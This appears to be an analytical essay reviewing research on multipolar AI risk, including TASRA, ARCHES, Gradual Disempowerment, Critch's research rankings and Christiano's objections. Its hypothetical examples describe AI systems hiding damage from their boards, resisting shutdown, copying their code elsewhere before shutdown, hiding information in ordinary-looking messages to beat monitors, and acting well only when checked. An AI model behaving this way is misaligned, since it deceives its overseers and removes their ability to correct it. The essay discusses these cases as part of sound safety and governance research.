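Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, gave the production web a place in a general classification of the ways AI could harm a whole society. Their method comes from safety engineering. Engineers who want to be sure they haven't overlooked a way for something to fail can draw a tree of questions whose answers cover every case. Critch and Russell ask who is accountable for the harm:

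| Question | If the answer is no | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Did one unified group create the technology? | Diffusion of responsibility | The production web |
| Did the creators expect a major effect on society? | Bigger than expected | A popular advice chatbot persuades whole groups of friends to quit their jobs |
| Did they expect a substantial risk? | Worse than expected | Negotiation software makes treaties so complex that governments can't manage without it |
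| Did they intend harm? | Wilful indifference | A company profits from problems that its product causes among its users |
| Were they acting mainly for a state? | Criminal weaponisation | Someone adapts a delivery drone to carry explosives |

If the answer to every question is yes, the harm is state weaponisation. The order matters because every question after the first is about what the creators expected or intended. Those questions make little sense if the creators never formed a group with expectations or intentions, though much earlier work assumed that they did.

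Critch and Russell give the 2010 flash crash as a real example of diffused responsibility. It took more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes, before people stepped in and undid the damage. They also invent a slower example, in which everyone uses a tool for its intended purpose. Employers use a public algorithm to check whether an applicant is likely to be arrested in the next year. People whose profiles it flags can't find work, some of them steal to get by, and the police use the same algorithm to decide whom to investigate. The algorithm learns from the arrests and then rates people with those profiles as even more likely to be arrested.

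Unlike in the earlier versions, the companies in the 2023 production web have learned their goals by imitating human business leaders, so they pursue some mixture of profit, size, market share and status. The ending is also less certain. People have to agree on when and how to stop the companies by physical force. In the best case they succeed, but stopping the companies brings decades of hardship and perhaps famine.

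Critch and Russell compare the regulation they want to food safety. Nobody can taste a trace of lead in one meal, but small amounts add up to widespread mental illness, so a public agency tests food. They think an institution will similarly have to watch how algorithms interact around the world, because the harm might be invisible to each company involved. It should also check whether people could still shut down or redirect what they call "the algorithmic economy". They suggest that large users of computing power could be required to report on it, as companies already report on their use of money.

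### When states and cultures stop needing people

The production web is about companies. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), including Krueger, make a similar argument about culture and the state as well, and list ARCHES and TASRA among the paper's forerunners. They think economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well both because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting or boycotting, and because none of the three has ever been able to function without people. They consider the second reason easier to overlook.

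In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP, and pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century. People's wishes therefore shape most of what the economy produces, and people have money to spend because employers need their work. If AI can do that work better and more cheaply, people lose income and, with it, influence as customers. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose out to firms that don't. Expecting automation also speeds it up, because people stop training for jobs they think machines will soon do.

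Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may still live well on dividends or state payments, but they have less and less say in what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, machines outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities. People might not be able to see either coming from wages. In a simplified model in the paper, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

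The owners of the companies might not stay in charge. The paper cites Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital isn't enough to keep power during rapid technological growth, since the English landed aristocracy entered the industrial revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs. This example shows that owners can lose their power, but because the entrepreneurs were people too, it leaves open whether machines could take it.

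Culture has depended on people to hold ideas and customs and pass them on. A belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them, which limited how harmful a lasting belief could be. An ideology that AI systems could produce, spread and keep alive among themselves would not be limited in this way. Kulveit and colleagues see an early, mostly harmless example in Sydney, the moody character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, reporters wrote about it, and this text entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies can now behave like Sydney after a few lines of prompting.

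States need people to pay taxes, serve in the army and police, and run the courts and offices. Even a dictator needs guards who will obey. A government funded by oil revenue needs its citizens less, so it can ignore most of them and buy the loyalty of the groups that matter, such as the military. A state funded by taxes from AI companies would be in a similar position, and its automated police would never refuse an order. It might also be able to predict and prevent protests. Elections could continue, but they would have less influence on what the government does.

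The economy, culture and the state can correct one another, as when a government regulates an industry, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that the influence can just as well be harmful. The tobacco industry, for example, spent money for decades to shape government policy and public attitudes. They add that even a successful correction can move the problem somewhere else. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, it makes up for lost wages, but people then depend for their income on a government that no longer needs them. If the state also protects them from harmful AI-made culture, it gains power over what they see and read. Meanwhile, companies, governments and individuals all have their own reasons to use more AI, and the companies that profit most can spend the most on lobbying for it.

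All of this can happen while each AI system does what its user asked. *Gradual Disempowerment* lists many possible countermeasures, from measuring how many corporate decisions AI makes to taxing AI revenue, but Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists gradual loss of control as a separate type of risk that is unintentional and involves many agents. Most of its suggestions are for coping with the effects, such as making sure people who lose their jobs can still meet their basic needs.

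Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that feedback in such scenarios only makes things worse, and that society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Historically, people have organised against new technologies, fought over them and changed their course. Jedlička expects serious social conflict over AI, which could start merely because people expect very powerful systems, much as a rumour can cause a run on a sound bank.

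The criticism is partly unfair. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, and in Critch's third version people demand a shutdown. But they mostly give reasons why resistance could fail, without showing that it would. In the example of the grocers, resistance that grows with automation would stop the process partway, so the outcome depends heavily on how strong that resistance would be.

### People who would let it happen

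Critch later answered that some people wouldn't resist at all. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch (2024) estimates a 35% chance that humanity loses control of one of the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) systems and dies out as a result. AGI is roughly AI that can do all the intellectual work people do. Critch sees a further 50% chance that humanity survives the first AGI systems but then gradually hands control of the Earth to AI, and dies out from pollution, loss of resources, war or some combination of these. Critch calls this second route "industrial dehumanization".

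The two figures don't overlap, so they add up to an 85% chance of extinction. If humanity survives the first danger, the second has a 50 in 65, or about 77%, chance of causing extinction. Critch expects most of this second danger between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050. The numbers are personal judgements rather than calculations, and Critch presents them as a forecast that people should try to change.

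The main cause in this account is what Critch calls successionism, the acceptance of machines as a species that will replace humanity. Some people accept this because they care only about their own goals. Others think humanity deserves to die out, or regard AI systems as its children. After talking to hundreds of colleagues, Critch believes that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, are okay with causing human extinction in the service of other goals. Their AI systems could be perfectly obedient, so Critch doesn't expect technical work on obedience to solve the problem. The proposed remedy is to strengthen industries that serve people and are of no use to machines, such as healthcare, farming and education. These industries would have a commercial interest in keeping people alive, and could lobby for it.

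On LessWrong, readers of *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* questioned both the danger and the remedy. One asked how people could keep regulations in their favour if they had no economic, political or military power. Critch answered that they couldn't, and would have to keep some power to survive. Another reader predicted that anything specific to humans would soon be tiny compared with industries that can grow as fast as machines do. A third pointed out that most economic and political power belongs to people who would strongly oppose human extinction. This reader thought the difficulty would be getting them to agree that extinction was approaching and on what to do about it, and that AI might help with both.

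This last objection seems the most serious. Even if one AI developer in ten is indifferent to humanity's survival, developers are a small part of the population and don't control most of its wealth. Such a minority could prevail only if competition kept rewarding it and everyone else failed to act together, and the production web scenario already depends on that assumption.

### Which decision goes wrong

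None of these stories identifies the decision that turns a useful economy into a deadly one. Critch and Russell acknowledge this. Halfway through their story, they introduce an inflection point that is hard for the characters to perceive, and they call the rest "just one way it could play out".

The missing decision is easier to look for in a single company. Suppose a mining firm in the production web has a human board, and its AI system plans a mine that will poison the region's water. The mine could go ahead in at least four ways.

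- The system hides the damage from the board. This is a failure of intent alignment, and it could happen with only one company in the world.
- The system reports the damage and the board wants to stop, but it can't shut the system down. This is a loss of control, which could also happen with one company.
- The board learns of the damage and approves the mine anyway, because a rival will dig there if it doesn't. All the boards would prefer an agreement not to dig. This is a bargaining failure, and every system involved may be aligned.
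- The board learns of the damage and doesn't care, because other people drink the water. This is an externality, and in its most extreme form it is Critch's successionism.

Details in the stories suggest different causes. In his 2021 post, Critch describes the companies' true objectives as "large and opaque networks of parameters", and the board members can't tell what their own companies are doing. Both details suggest that individual systems have failed their owners. The countries that loosen their rules to keep up with their neighbours look more like a bargaining failure, and the 2024 post is mainly about people who don't care. Some readers of the 2021 post, including Christiano and the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy, thought the biggest problems still lay with the agents themselves.

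The production web is also an odd example of a bargaining failure, because its companies are extremely good at bargaining and become faster and more creative negotiators as they automate. In the fast version, the three organisations with the self-building factories divide the Earth and the space above it among themselves to avoid a conflict. Systems that can reach an agreement like that could presumably also agree to leave enough oxygen for people if anyone they worked for had asked them to, but Critch doesn't say whether anyone did.

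## Which research the argument favoured

In June 2020, Critch and Krueger described 29 research directions in ARCHES but declined to rank them. That November, Critch scored ten existing areas of AI research by how much they help existential safety. He gave some areas low scores, including 1 out of 10 for preference learning, which teaches machines what people want and was central to alignment work at the time. Krueger did not sign the ranking, so its scores don't necessarily reflect the position of ARCHES.

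### Twenty-nine directions

Critch and Krueger sort their research directions first by the four kinds of delegation, then by whether the work would mainly improve people's comprehension, instruction or control of AI systems.

| | Comprehension | Instruction | Control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single/single | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Single/multi | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Multi/single | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
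| Multi/multi | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Although the argument is about many principals and many systems, only four of the 29 research directions listed involve many of both, and 20 have a single principal.

Part of the imbalance comes from how ARCHES classifies research directions. It lists a direction that would help with several kinds of delegation under the simplest one, so transparency counts as single/single even though both a system's owner and a regulator could use it. It lists little under multi/single comprehension because a tool that helps one person understand a system will usually help a committee too. ARCHES was also meant to point readers to existing work for each direction, and the earlier agendas it reviewed had mostly left out multiple principals. The number of directions listed under each kind of delegation therefore reflects how little anyone had worked out about multi/multi delegation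 by 2020 more than it reflects which kinds ARCHES treats as important.

The order of the rows reflects how Critch and Krueger expect knowledge to build up: findings about single/single delegation should help with single/multi and multi/single, and findings about those should help with multi/multi. For example, North, the grocery company, will struggle to follow the communication between its pricing and forecasting agents if it can't understand either agent alone. A regulator who wants to understand how North's fleet interacts with South's will need whatever North has learned. This view makes single/single research a foundation for the rest, so it is much more favourable to alignment research than Critch's later scores are.

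The claim applies only to knowledge. If a breakthrough in single/single delegation leads several companies to release powerful systems before anyone understands how they will interact, the breakthrough has done harm even though it helped later research. Critch and Krueger therefore distinguish research benefits from deployment benefits. They don't test the claim that knowledge flows in this order.

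### One direction of each kind

The first single/single direction is transparency and explainability. People tend to predict what others will do by imagining themselves in their place, and this fails with machines. For example, researchers made a toy turtle that a standard image classifier classified as a rifle from almost every angle. ARCHES suggests measuring how well people can understand a system and including that measure in its training objective.

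If people reward explanations for satisfying them rather than for matching the system's actual reasoning, training will teach the system to deceive them whenever it has made a mistake. Critch and Krueger list side effects like this for every research direction. Another side effect of this direction is that better tools would let engineers build more complicated systems, and the tools might stop working just as the systems became dangerous.

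Interpretable machine language, a single/multi research direction, deals with the messages that a principal's AI systems send one another. North's agents might drift into a code that no employee can read. One suggestion is to have a person read a few of the messages and penalise the sender heavily for any that make no sense. If an obscure message saves an agent one unit of effort and a person reads one message in a thousand, the penalty has to be more than 1,000 units, or the agent still gains on average by being obscure. If the reader spots only half of the obscure messages, it has to be more than 2,000. No penalty is large enough if the reader never spots them, which could happen if the agents learn to hide information inside messages that look ordinary. Software that can already follow human conversation might check the messages that people don't have time to read.

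Under multi/single delegation, ARCHES proposes privacy for operating committees. Suppose one member of the residents' committee suspects that the building's purchasing system is misaligned and wants to propose shutting it down. If the vote fails and the system hears about it, the system might make a later shutdown harder, so the member may prefer to keep quiet. Closed doors and good computer security would help, and Critch and Krueger would also have the system ignore the committee's private discussions even if it overhears them. The mathematics could come from research on fairness, where a lender's software must not let certain facts about an applicant affect its decision. But if the system never acts on what it overhears, nobody may notice the leak, and anyone who later switches this feature off will have a system that can use the secrets it has collected.

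The next direction is roughly the opposite, to build a system that models how the committee deliberates so it can work out what the members would have decided in a longer meeting. Critch and Krueger note the conflict and call reconciling the two directions a potentially important problem.

The last of the 29, human-compatible equilibria, is the closest to the production web. Alice, a business owner, writes a blog to attract clients. Her competitors hire firms to improve their search rankings, so she hires one too. The firm handles only the layout at first, then the headlines too, and eventually writes everything. ARCHES asks when a person in Alice's position would be able to stay involved.

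The formal version starts from a game in which each player submits a computer program and the two programs then interact. They are in "program equilibrium" if neither player, after seeing the other's program, would want to replace their own. The more familiar Nash equilibrium is about whether a player would want to change strategy, while this is about whether someone would want to replace the player altogether. To apply it to a person H and an AI system Q, researchers need a program P that imitates the person. H and Q have a human-compatible equilibrium if

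- P and Q are in program equilibrium, and
- P playing against Q predicts very well how H would play against Q.

People could fail this test because they are too slow, make worse decisions, or can't let others inspect their minds the way a program can be inspected. They pass trivially if the game rewards only humans. Critch and Krueger ask whether there is any other way to pass, and leave the question open.

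The table's cell for single/multi control is also empty. Critch and Krueger describe problems there but say they found no direction that researchers could act on. It may be unsafe to shut down every agent in a fleet at once even if shutting down any one of them is safe, just as a hospital can manage without one doctor but not without all of them. A partial shutdown may be worse. If the command reaches the air traffic controllers but not the pilots, planes will take off with nobody directing them. An agent might also send a copy of its code to another machine before it shuts down.

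Engineers have methods for shutting down parts of computer networks, but these are mostly described in patents and rely on components that follow fixed rules. This leaves a gap even when all the systems have a single owner and there is no conflict of interest, because a good solution for one system can be inadequate for several.

### Why rivals might share a system

Nobody will use a technique for sharing control of an AI system unless companies or governments want to share control. Critch and Krueger describe four objectives for which companies or governments might want to do so.

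The broadest research direction is collaborative governance, in which several parties exchange reliable information and commitments about the AI they oversee. They could pool what they know, and would probably give more weight to goals they all have, such as survival. ARCHES does not treat collaboration as good in itself, because one partner's failure can cause others to fail, companies can collude against the public, and a group can talk itself into a mistake.

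Sharing control could also prevent races. If a powerful system can take instructions from only one party, every rival has a reason to build it first and to skimp on safety. If it can take in the beliefs and values of several parties, they can build it together instead. Suppose that Alpha has a 60% chance of winning a race against Beta, that the prize is worth 100, and that racing carries a 10% risk of a disaster that leaves nothing for anyone. Racing is then worth 54 to Alpha and 36 to Beta. If they build the system together without that risk and split the prize 60 to 40, both do better. These numbers are invented, but ARCHES does suggest that a trusted third party could help rivals agree on who would probably win, so that the likely winner gets somewhat more influence. However, antitrust law exists partly to stop leading companies from making arrangements like this.

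The third objective is to reduce idiosyncratic risk-taking, in which one group accepts a danger to everybody for a goal that only it cares about. Suppose a project is worth 10 to one group, but its risk amounts to a loss of 6 for that group and 6 for another. The first group would go ahead if it decided alone, since its net gain is 4. A committee of both groups that added up their gains and losses would refuse, because together they have a net loss of 2.

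This works only for people with a seat on the committee. If each of three groups loses 4 from the risk but only two of them have seats, the committee counts a net gain of 2 and approves, although the three groups together lose 2. The third group is then in the same position as the residents kept awake by the night vans. Critch and Krueger add that a larger committee may struggle more to coordinate, and that each member may leave the others to deal with the common danger.

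The last objective is to make "existential safety systems" possible. These are organisations of people and machines whose main purpose is to protect humanity from dangers on the scale of extinction. One might monitor factories around the world for the ability to build something very destructive, warn of conflicts between states or between AI systems, or issue shutdown commands. An organisation with that much power could badly misuse it, so many countries would insist on a share of control. If they can't agree on the terms, the organisation may never exist. The earlier objectives are partly meant to make such an agreement easier.

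### Scores for ten areas

The November ranking covers only areas in which groups were already publishing. Critch calls the scores "entirely subjective" and says they give essentially no weight to other researchers' judgement. Each area also gets a score for neglect, which measures how far technical progress falls short of what Critch thinks is needed, so a fashionable area can still count as neglected.

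| Research area | People / AI systems | Helpfulness | Neglect 2015 | Neglect 2020 | Neglect 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Multi/multi | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Interpretability | Single/single | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Computational social choice | Multi/single | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Fairness | Multi/single | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Human-robot interaction | Single/single | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
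| Side-effect minimisation | Single/single | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Agent foundations | Zero/single | 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Zero/multi | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Preference learning | Single/single | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Robustness to new conditions | Zero/single | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

"Zero" means that researchers can work in the area without considering any people. Helpfulness depends on how anyone might use the results, including people who don't care about existential safety, so a careful researcher can learn a great deal from an area that scores low. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are and how they decide, gets 8 for educational value, more than any other area. It gets only 3 for helpfulness because an advertiser who wants to control public opinion could use the same understanding.

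### Showing that a demand can be met

Most of the scores follow from a theory about how technical research affects politics. Critch thinks present-day research helps existential safety mainly by anticipating governance demands 10 to 30 years ahead, and by showing that companies could meet them. A governance demand is social or political pressure for AI to produce or avoid some effect on society, such as "AI should be fair" or "AI should not lead to human extinction".

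Suppose the city council wants delivery agents to take account of the sleep of people who live along their routes. If nobody has built an agent that can do this without ruining the business, North can tell the council that it's impossible, and may believe it. That claim is harder to make if researchers have published a method that works, and harder still once South adopts the method. The council can then write the requirement into law without seeming unreasonable. Critch calls this legitimising a demand, and warns researchers not to exaggerate how complete their solutions are, since that would devalue legitimacy.

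The theory gives a reason to start research before companies face pressure, because a company can dismiss a demand much more easily when the method for meeting it is ten years away than when it is one year away. But the demands about fairness in 2020 were far smaller than a demand that the world economy remain survivable. Critch hopes that meeting the smaller demands will make the whole field easier to govern, which is plausible but hard to check.

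Interpretability gets one of the two highest scores, largely for what it could do among many principals, even though the table classifies it as single/single. It helps developers avoid misjudging what they build, and it lets others hold a system to account before it does harm. Critch thinks its most important use may be to let rival companies and countries inspect each other's systems well enough to cooperate and sign treaties.

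The case for accountability rests on a comparison with drug companies. To make a synthetic virus, a company must follow standard procedures, submit to outside audits and show that it can handle the virus safely, but in 2020 a technology company could develop any algorithm in a private laboratory. Critch hopes that researchers who are uncomfortable with "black box" products will become uncomfortable with black-box companies too. That is a roundabout way to change an industry, and a score of 8 seems generous. Critch also argues more directly that, in an economy full of AI services, automated accountability methods could detect harmful behaviour that arises from many systems at once, such as extreme pollution.

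Computational social choice uses algorithms to turn many people's preferences into one decision. Critch expects that once companies are selling aligned systems widely, society will become too fast and complicated for people to monitor, and algorithms will have to hold other algorithms to account. People will need to decide what rules those algorithms enforce. Critch thinks it would be a terrible idea to leave that decision to future AI systems, because people who hadn't studied the question couldn't tell whether the systems' answers were reasonable.

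Fairness research gets researchers to think about society as a whole, and Critch points out that it is unfair to put all of humanity at risk without asking people. Human-robot interaction scores well because it makes researchers think about real people and their weaknesses. Critch would like most AI researchers to move into the field, and thinks there would be a more than 1% chance of that happening if 100 more researchers made this shift their goal.

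Side-effect minimisation could be very useful in a world with many parties, but most of the work so far has been about accidents. Critch cares more about externalities, and most of all about those caused by two systems interacting, because harm with no single culprit is hard to address through the law.

Robustness and preference learning come last because companies need both to sell their products, so Critch thinks progress in them mostly brings forward the release of powerful AI. Critch left intent alignment out of the table because he found too little technical writing on it to judge, but in the post he reaches the same conclusion about alignment research in general.

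In a comment on Critch's post, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah used Critch's own theory to object to the rankings. Shah argued that most governance demands will be for systems that satisfy some vague phrase like "fair" or "not deceptive". Someone has to work out which behaviour satisfies the phrase, train the system to behave that way, which is very close to preference learning, and make sure that it still does in new situations, which is robustness. So these two areas, which are at the bottom of the table, might be among the best means of doing what the theory recommends. Companies might do this work anyway, but that would affect how neglected the areas are, which the table rates in separate columns.

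### Many agents and a low score

Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several AI systems by trial and error in a shared environment. It gets 2 for helpfulness, even though it looks like the obvious field for people who worry about many AI systems.

Critch's reason is that its most likely users are companies that want to deploy fleets of fast-moving machines. The most useful projects would find ways for separately trained systems to cooperate when their tasks put them in competition, because that could prevent conflicts in which people get hurt. But machines that cooperate very well with each other might also collude against people, or gradually replace them because people cooperate more slowly. The companies in the production web already bargain with one another extremely well, and this research could make them better at it. ARCHES raises the same concern about its research direction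 on coordination. Critch and Krueger suggest there that methods in which a human could be one of the parties may be considerably safer than ones that leave humans out.

The scores as a whole fit this explanation. The three areas with no people in them average 2 for helpfulness, the four with one person average 4.75, and the three with several people average 7. The average hardly changes with the number of AI systems. It is 4.5 for areas with one system and 5 for the two areas with several. The groups are small and the scores are one person's, but they suggest that Critch prioritised the "many people" half of the argument.

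Sammy Martin, who was doing research on learning systems and voting, pointed out in the comments that the research areas overlap. Someone who trains AI systems in a social dilemma and designs a voting rule to help them cooperate is doing both multi-agent learning and computational social choice. The same project could score 2 or 7 depending on which area it is counted under. Critch does give multi-agent learning 6 for educational value, because it shows researchers how hard it is to get a group of systems to behave well.

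### Whose demands

Daniel Filan, who has interviewed both Critch and Christiano about their work, objected that Critch's post is too friendly to existing governance demands. He argued that many of them are unjust and do little for existential safety. An industry can capture its regulator and get rules that are lenient for established companies and strict for newcomers. People who know little about an activity can restrict it without caring whether they stop legitimate uses.

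Filan's main example was the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR. Critch had praised it as a first step towards collective bargaining between humanity, at least in Europe, and technology companies. Filan replied that the European Union isn't the same as the people of Europe. Corporate boards already align companies with some interests of some people, and the law adds other interests of other people. Whether that is an improvement depends on the details of how the rules work.

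Critch answered that the GDPR is valuable as a start. It gives governments, and through them the public, a say in what companies may design their systems to know about people, and they can now amend the rules without first arguing about whether to have any. Critch defended fairness research similarly, arguing that people fight less when things are fairer, and that it matters more that AI researchers think about fairness at all than that they have found the best definition.

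Critch and Filan ended up closer to agreement than they began. Critch endorsed Filan's conclusion that researchers should help with legitimate demands but shouldn't assume that demands are usually legitimate. Filan had already granted that letting more people make demands of AI companies probably helps existential safety, since nearly everyone wants humanity to survive and outsiders may be less biased about a company's dangers than its own staff. The objection therefore does little damage to the general theory but more to the score for accountability, because much depends on whom a company has to answer to. A first law that favours certain companies can be hard to improve if those companies have since grown powerful enough to defend it.

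Koen Holtman, who once worked for a maker of medical equipment, raised a more practical problem. Such companies have to document every step of development and testing, and a regulator can keep a product off the market if the records are inadequate. Governments could require the same of AI companies without any new technology, so Holtman ranked interpretability, fairness and accountability lower than Critch did. His argument is convincing for demands about how a company works, but meeting a demand about what a system does, such as that it must not deceive its users, still requires knowing how to build and test such a system. One commenter asked for detailed examples of important future demands that would have to wait for progress in these areas, and Critch's post would be stronger with some.

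### The forecasts for 2030

Critch expected neglect to fall most between 2020 and 2030 in interpretability, from 6 to 2, and in multi-agent learning, from 4 to 0. Preference learning, already at 1, would fall to 0. If neglect falls at a steady rate, the scores for 2026 should be about 3.6, 1.6 and 0.4.

Preference learning has gone much as Critch predicted. Learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer, is now a standard way to turn a language model into an assistant. It is the first example of teaching models human-aligned objectives in *technical ai safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025), a list on the Effective Altruism Forum. The same list has a separate heading for failures that arise when training pushes hard on an objective, including systems that get high scores without doing what people wanted.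 Critch measures progress relative to need, so a score near zero is right only if these failures belong to some other field, and Shah would probably say they don't.

Many people work on interpretability. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has at least 25 authors, from companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind and universities including Harvard and MIT. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, in *Other interpretability*, estimates that one branch of the field alone has 30 to 60 full-time researchers.

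Progress is harder to judge than headcount. As the title of Sharkey and colleagues' paper indicates, much remained unsolved in 2025, and some researchers have adopted more modest goals. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind explained in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, why the team had changed its approach. According to Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), this approach aims to solve concrete safety problems with light tools instead of reverse-engineering the whole model. One such tool is a probe, a simple program that reads a particular piece of information from a model's internal activity. More basic work also continues. In *Circuits Updates* (2026), Anthropic presents early results from June on sparse autoencoders, which break that activity down into simpler parts, and asks readers to treat the results like something a colleague mentions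 at a lab meeting.

So a drop to between 3 and 4 by 2026 seems plausible for effort, but perhaps optimistic for results. Critch also expected companies to take up interpretability for their own purposes, and warned that this would make the area less exciting if it crowded out civic uses. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety lists detecting hidden goals and misalignment that emerges unexpectedly as the uses of pragmatic work. These uses matter for safety, but they mainly serve a developer examining its own model. Critch thought the most important use might be letting one country verify another's system without learning its secrets, which is a different problem.

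The forecast for multi-agent learning is the hardest to check, because Critch was predicting progress in the whole field, not only in work meant for safety. He expected progress because systems can learn a great deal by practising against each other. But many of the agents that companies now run side by side are language models, which didn't need to be trained together from the start. The subject became prominent late among people who work on safety. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety added a section called "Multi-agent First" only in 2025, by which time it had grown to about 800 links from about 200 in 2023, partly because of a more thorough search. The *technical ai safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* also gives multi-agent alignment its own category, which includes cooperative AI and the design of rules for groups. A single neglect score can't show whether a field has many ways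 to make agents work together but little knowledge of how those agents will affect everyone else.

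## The case for aligning single systems first

Critch's post ranked preference learning near the bottom and concluded that progress on alignment does little for humanity's survival. Several alignment researchers objected in the comments, first to the ranking and then, in 2021, to the production web. Christiano wrote the most, and Kosoy, Shah and Carl Shulman, who has written about AI risk for many years, largely agreed with him. They think the catastrophes Critch describes mostly require individual systems to fail the people they work for, though none of them denies that many people will delegate to many AI systems.

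Their basic argument is that AI systems may end up trying to do things nobody wants, which would be very bad if they are much more competent than people. This is less likely if developers can control what their systems try to do. Critch had described two uses for alignment. It could serve as a metaphor for steering AI's global effects, and it could help in building powerful systems designed to make the world safer, which he compared to taking over the world. In a comment on Critch's ranking, Christiano answered that preventing AI from doing what nobody wants is a direct benefit, not a metaphor. Aligned AI could also help people negotiate and draft agreements, which doesn't require anyone to take over the world.

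### Aligned AI in ordinary institutions

Suppose researchers learn to build a system that reliably tries to do what one person wants. Christiano sees two default ways to get from there to a world of many principals and many systems.

Organisations can use such a system as individuals do. North, the grocery company, already has shareholders, a board and procedures for settling disputes, and it can direct its AI towards whatever it decides through them. A government can do the same. AI systems can also take part in existing institutions on behalf of their principals. The family's assistant already shops for them in a market, and it could also follow the council's debate about night vans and tell the family when to object.

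Critch worried that a world full of aligned systems would become too complicated for people to follow. Christiano's remedy is to make AI better at representing people's interests as they try to understand and influence society. If the residents can't follow what the grocers' agents are doing, they need an assistant that can follow it and will explain it honestly, and building that assistant is a single/single problem.

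Christiano agrees that much other work would remain, and that today's legal system may not be up to the challenge. People could reform institutions in anticipation of AI, or make AI relatively better at the tasks that help guide society. Christiano considers the reforms among the most important things anyone can do to improve the world, but doesn't think computer scientists are the best people for either job. Christiano also wouldn't put computational social choice or multi-agent learning near the top of his own list.

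Sammy Martin replied that nobody can know in advance whether governing AI takes the same reforms as governing well in general. Martin suggested that experiments with AI systems in social dilemmas might reveal a damaging way of coordinating that one particular regulation could prevent. Christiano agreed and said he did not want to put all hope in alignment. He disagreed with Critch's claim that the other areas matter much more even before accounting for how neglected they are.

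Some of those other areas may also depend on alignment. The commenter Nisan gave the example of an agent that helps two people draw up a contract within a policy written by a third person. Building it requires first knowing how to build an agent that does what one person wants, and a roughly aligned agent might not be good enough.

### Why an aligned firm would harm its owners

Kosoy's first reaction to the production web story was that it describes ordinary misalignment, because the management assistants aren't aligned with the companies' owners. Critch asked for a specific decision in the story that showed this. Christiano answered by asking what an aligned firm would do at each stage.

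In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, each company's objective is loosely "maximizing production". Christiano asked why a company would have this objective if its systems served its shareholders. Competition gives a company a reason to produce cheaply and reinvest its profits, but it doesn't determine what the company eventually does with the proceeds. An aligned company would automate just as fast, trade with the same automated suppliers and grow about as quickly, then use its wealth as its shareholders wished. If water and oxygen were running out while the factories still had plenty of electricity, its systems would put as much effort into securing water and oxygen as they had into securing electricity.

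One commenter pointed out that even today's companies aim to raise the share price rather than to benefit their shareholders, which can mean poisoning the river that a shareholder drinks from. Someone who owns shares in both North and South may also lose money when North ruins South. An AI system that faithfully pursued the share price could therefore do a lot of harm. But shareholders running out of oxygen would presumably tell the company to stop, so the story still needs a reason why the company wouldn't listen.

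Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree, and that Christiano was treating it as something a system either has or lacks. In Critch's view, the companies in the story are aligned well enough to be useful, and then their alignment gradually slips. They chase short-term profit because they have failed to agree on something better. Christiano was happy to talk about degrees but thought this didn't change the diagnosis. He argued that the systems know they could do much better for their principals and don't care, and that the story is dangerous exactly to the extent that this is true.

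### Why the chief executive doesn't warn the board

Christiano also asked why an aligned automated chief executive wouldn't sit down with the board and explain where things were heading. Critch's answer describes how the two might stop talking:

1. The executive meets the board regularly, and the board corrects it when its decisions drift from what the board wants.
2. The board notices that these meetings make the company slower than its rivals.
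3. The board tells the executive to act without them. It warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway.
4. Other boards do the same. They all wish the others would stop, but neither they nor their AI systems manage to reach an agreement. (Critch suggests that antitrust law may be part of the reason.)

Critch thinks the root of the problem is a bargaining failure between companies and countries. He admits that making alignment easier would reduce the temptation to skip it, but he would rather have the next researcher work on how companies and countries could reach an agreement.

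Christiano considers the executive in this story a central example of misalignment. It keeps the board content with each decision while moving further from what the board really wants. If it behaves well only when somebody checks, and understands that its unchecked decisions will lead to the board's death, it isn't trying to help the board. On this view, alignment research is meant to prevent this drift, which would happen if companies deployed existing methods without any progress.

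Another commenter suggested that the two were imagining different meetings. If a small team can check and correct the executive in a couple of days, the executive was only slightly misaligned, and competition causes most of the harm. If checking takes a large fraction of the effort that went into training the system, Christiano's description fits better. Neither description fits well when the board doesn't yet know what it wants, for instance about a merger that nobody had imagined a week earlier. Even a perfectly loyal executive can't follow wishes the board hasn't formed yet, so skipping the meeting does have a downside.

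The last step of Critch's account is still hard to explain. A commenter asked why one or more of the automated executives wouldn't foresee the problem, propose a scheme to their boards and then arrange it with the other companies. Christiano agrees with Critch that an aligned system isn't automatically good at bargaining, but the companies in the production web are already good at it.

### What it costs to keep human values

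Critch also argued that organisations with no purpose except getting more resources tend to outcompete those that care about something else. Christiano replied that this happens extremely slowly. If everyone else saves 99% of their income and one group saves only 95%, the group's share of the world falls by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold.

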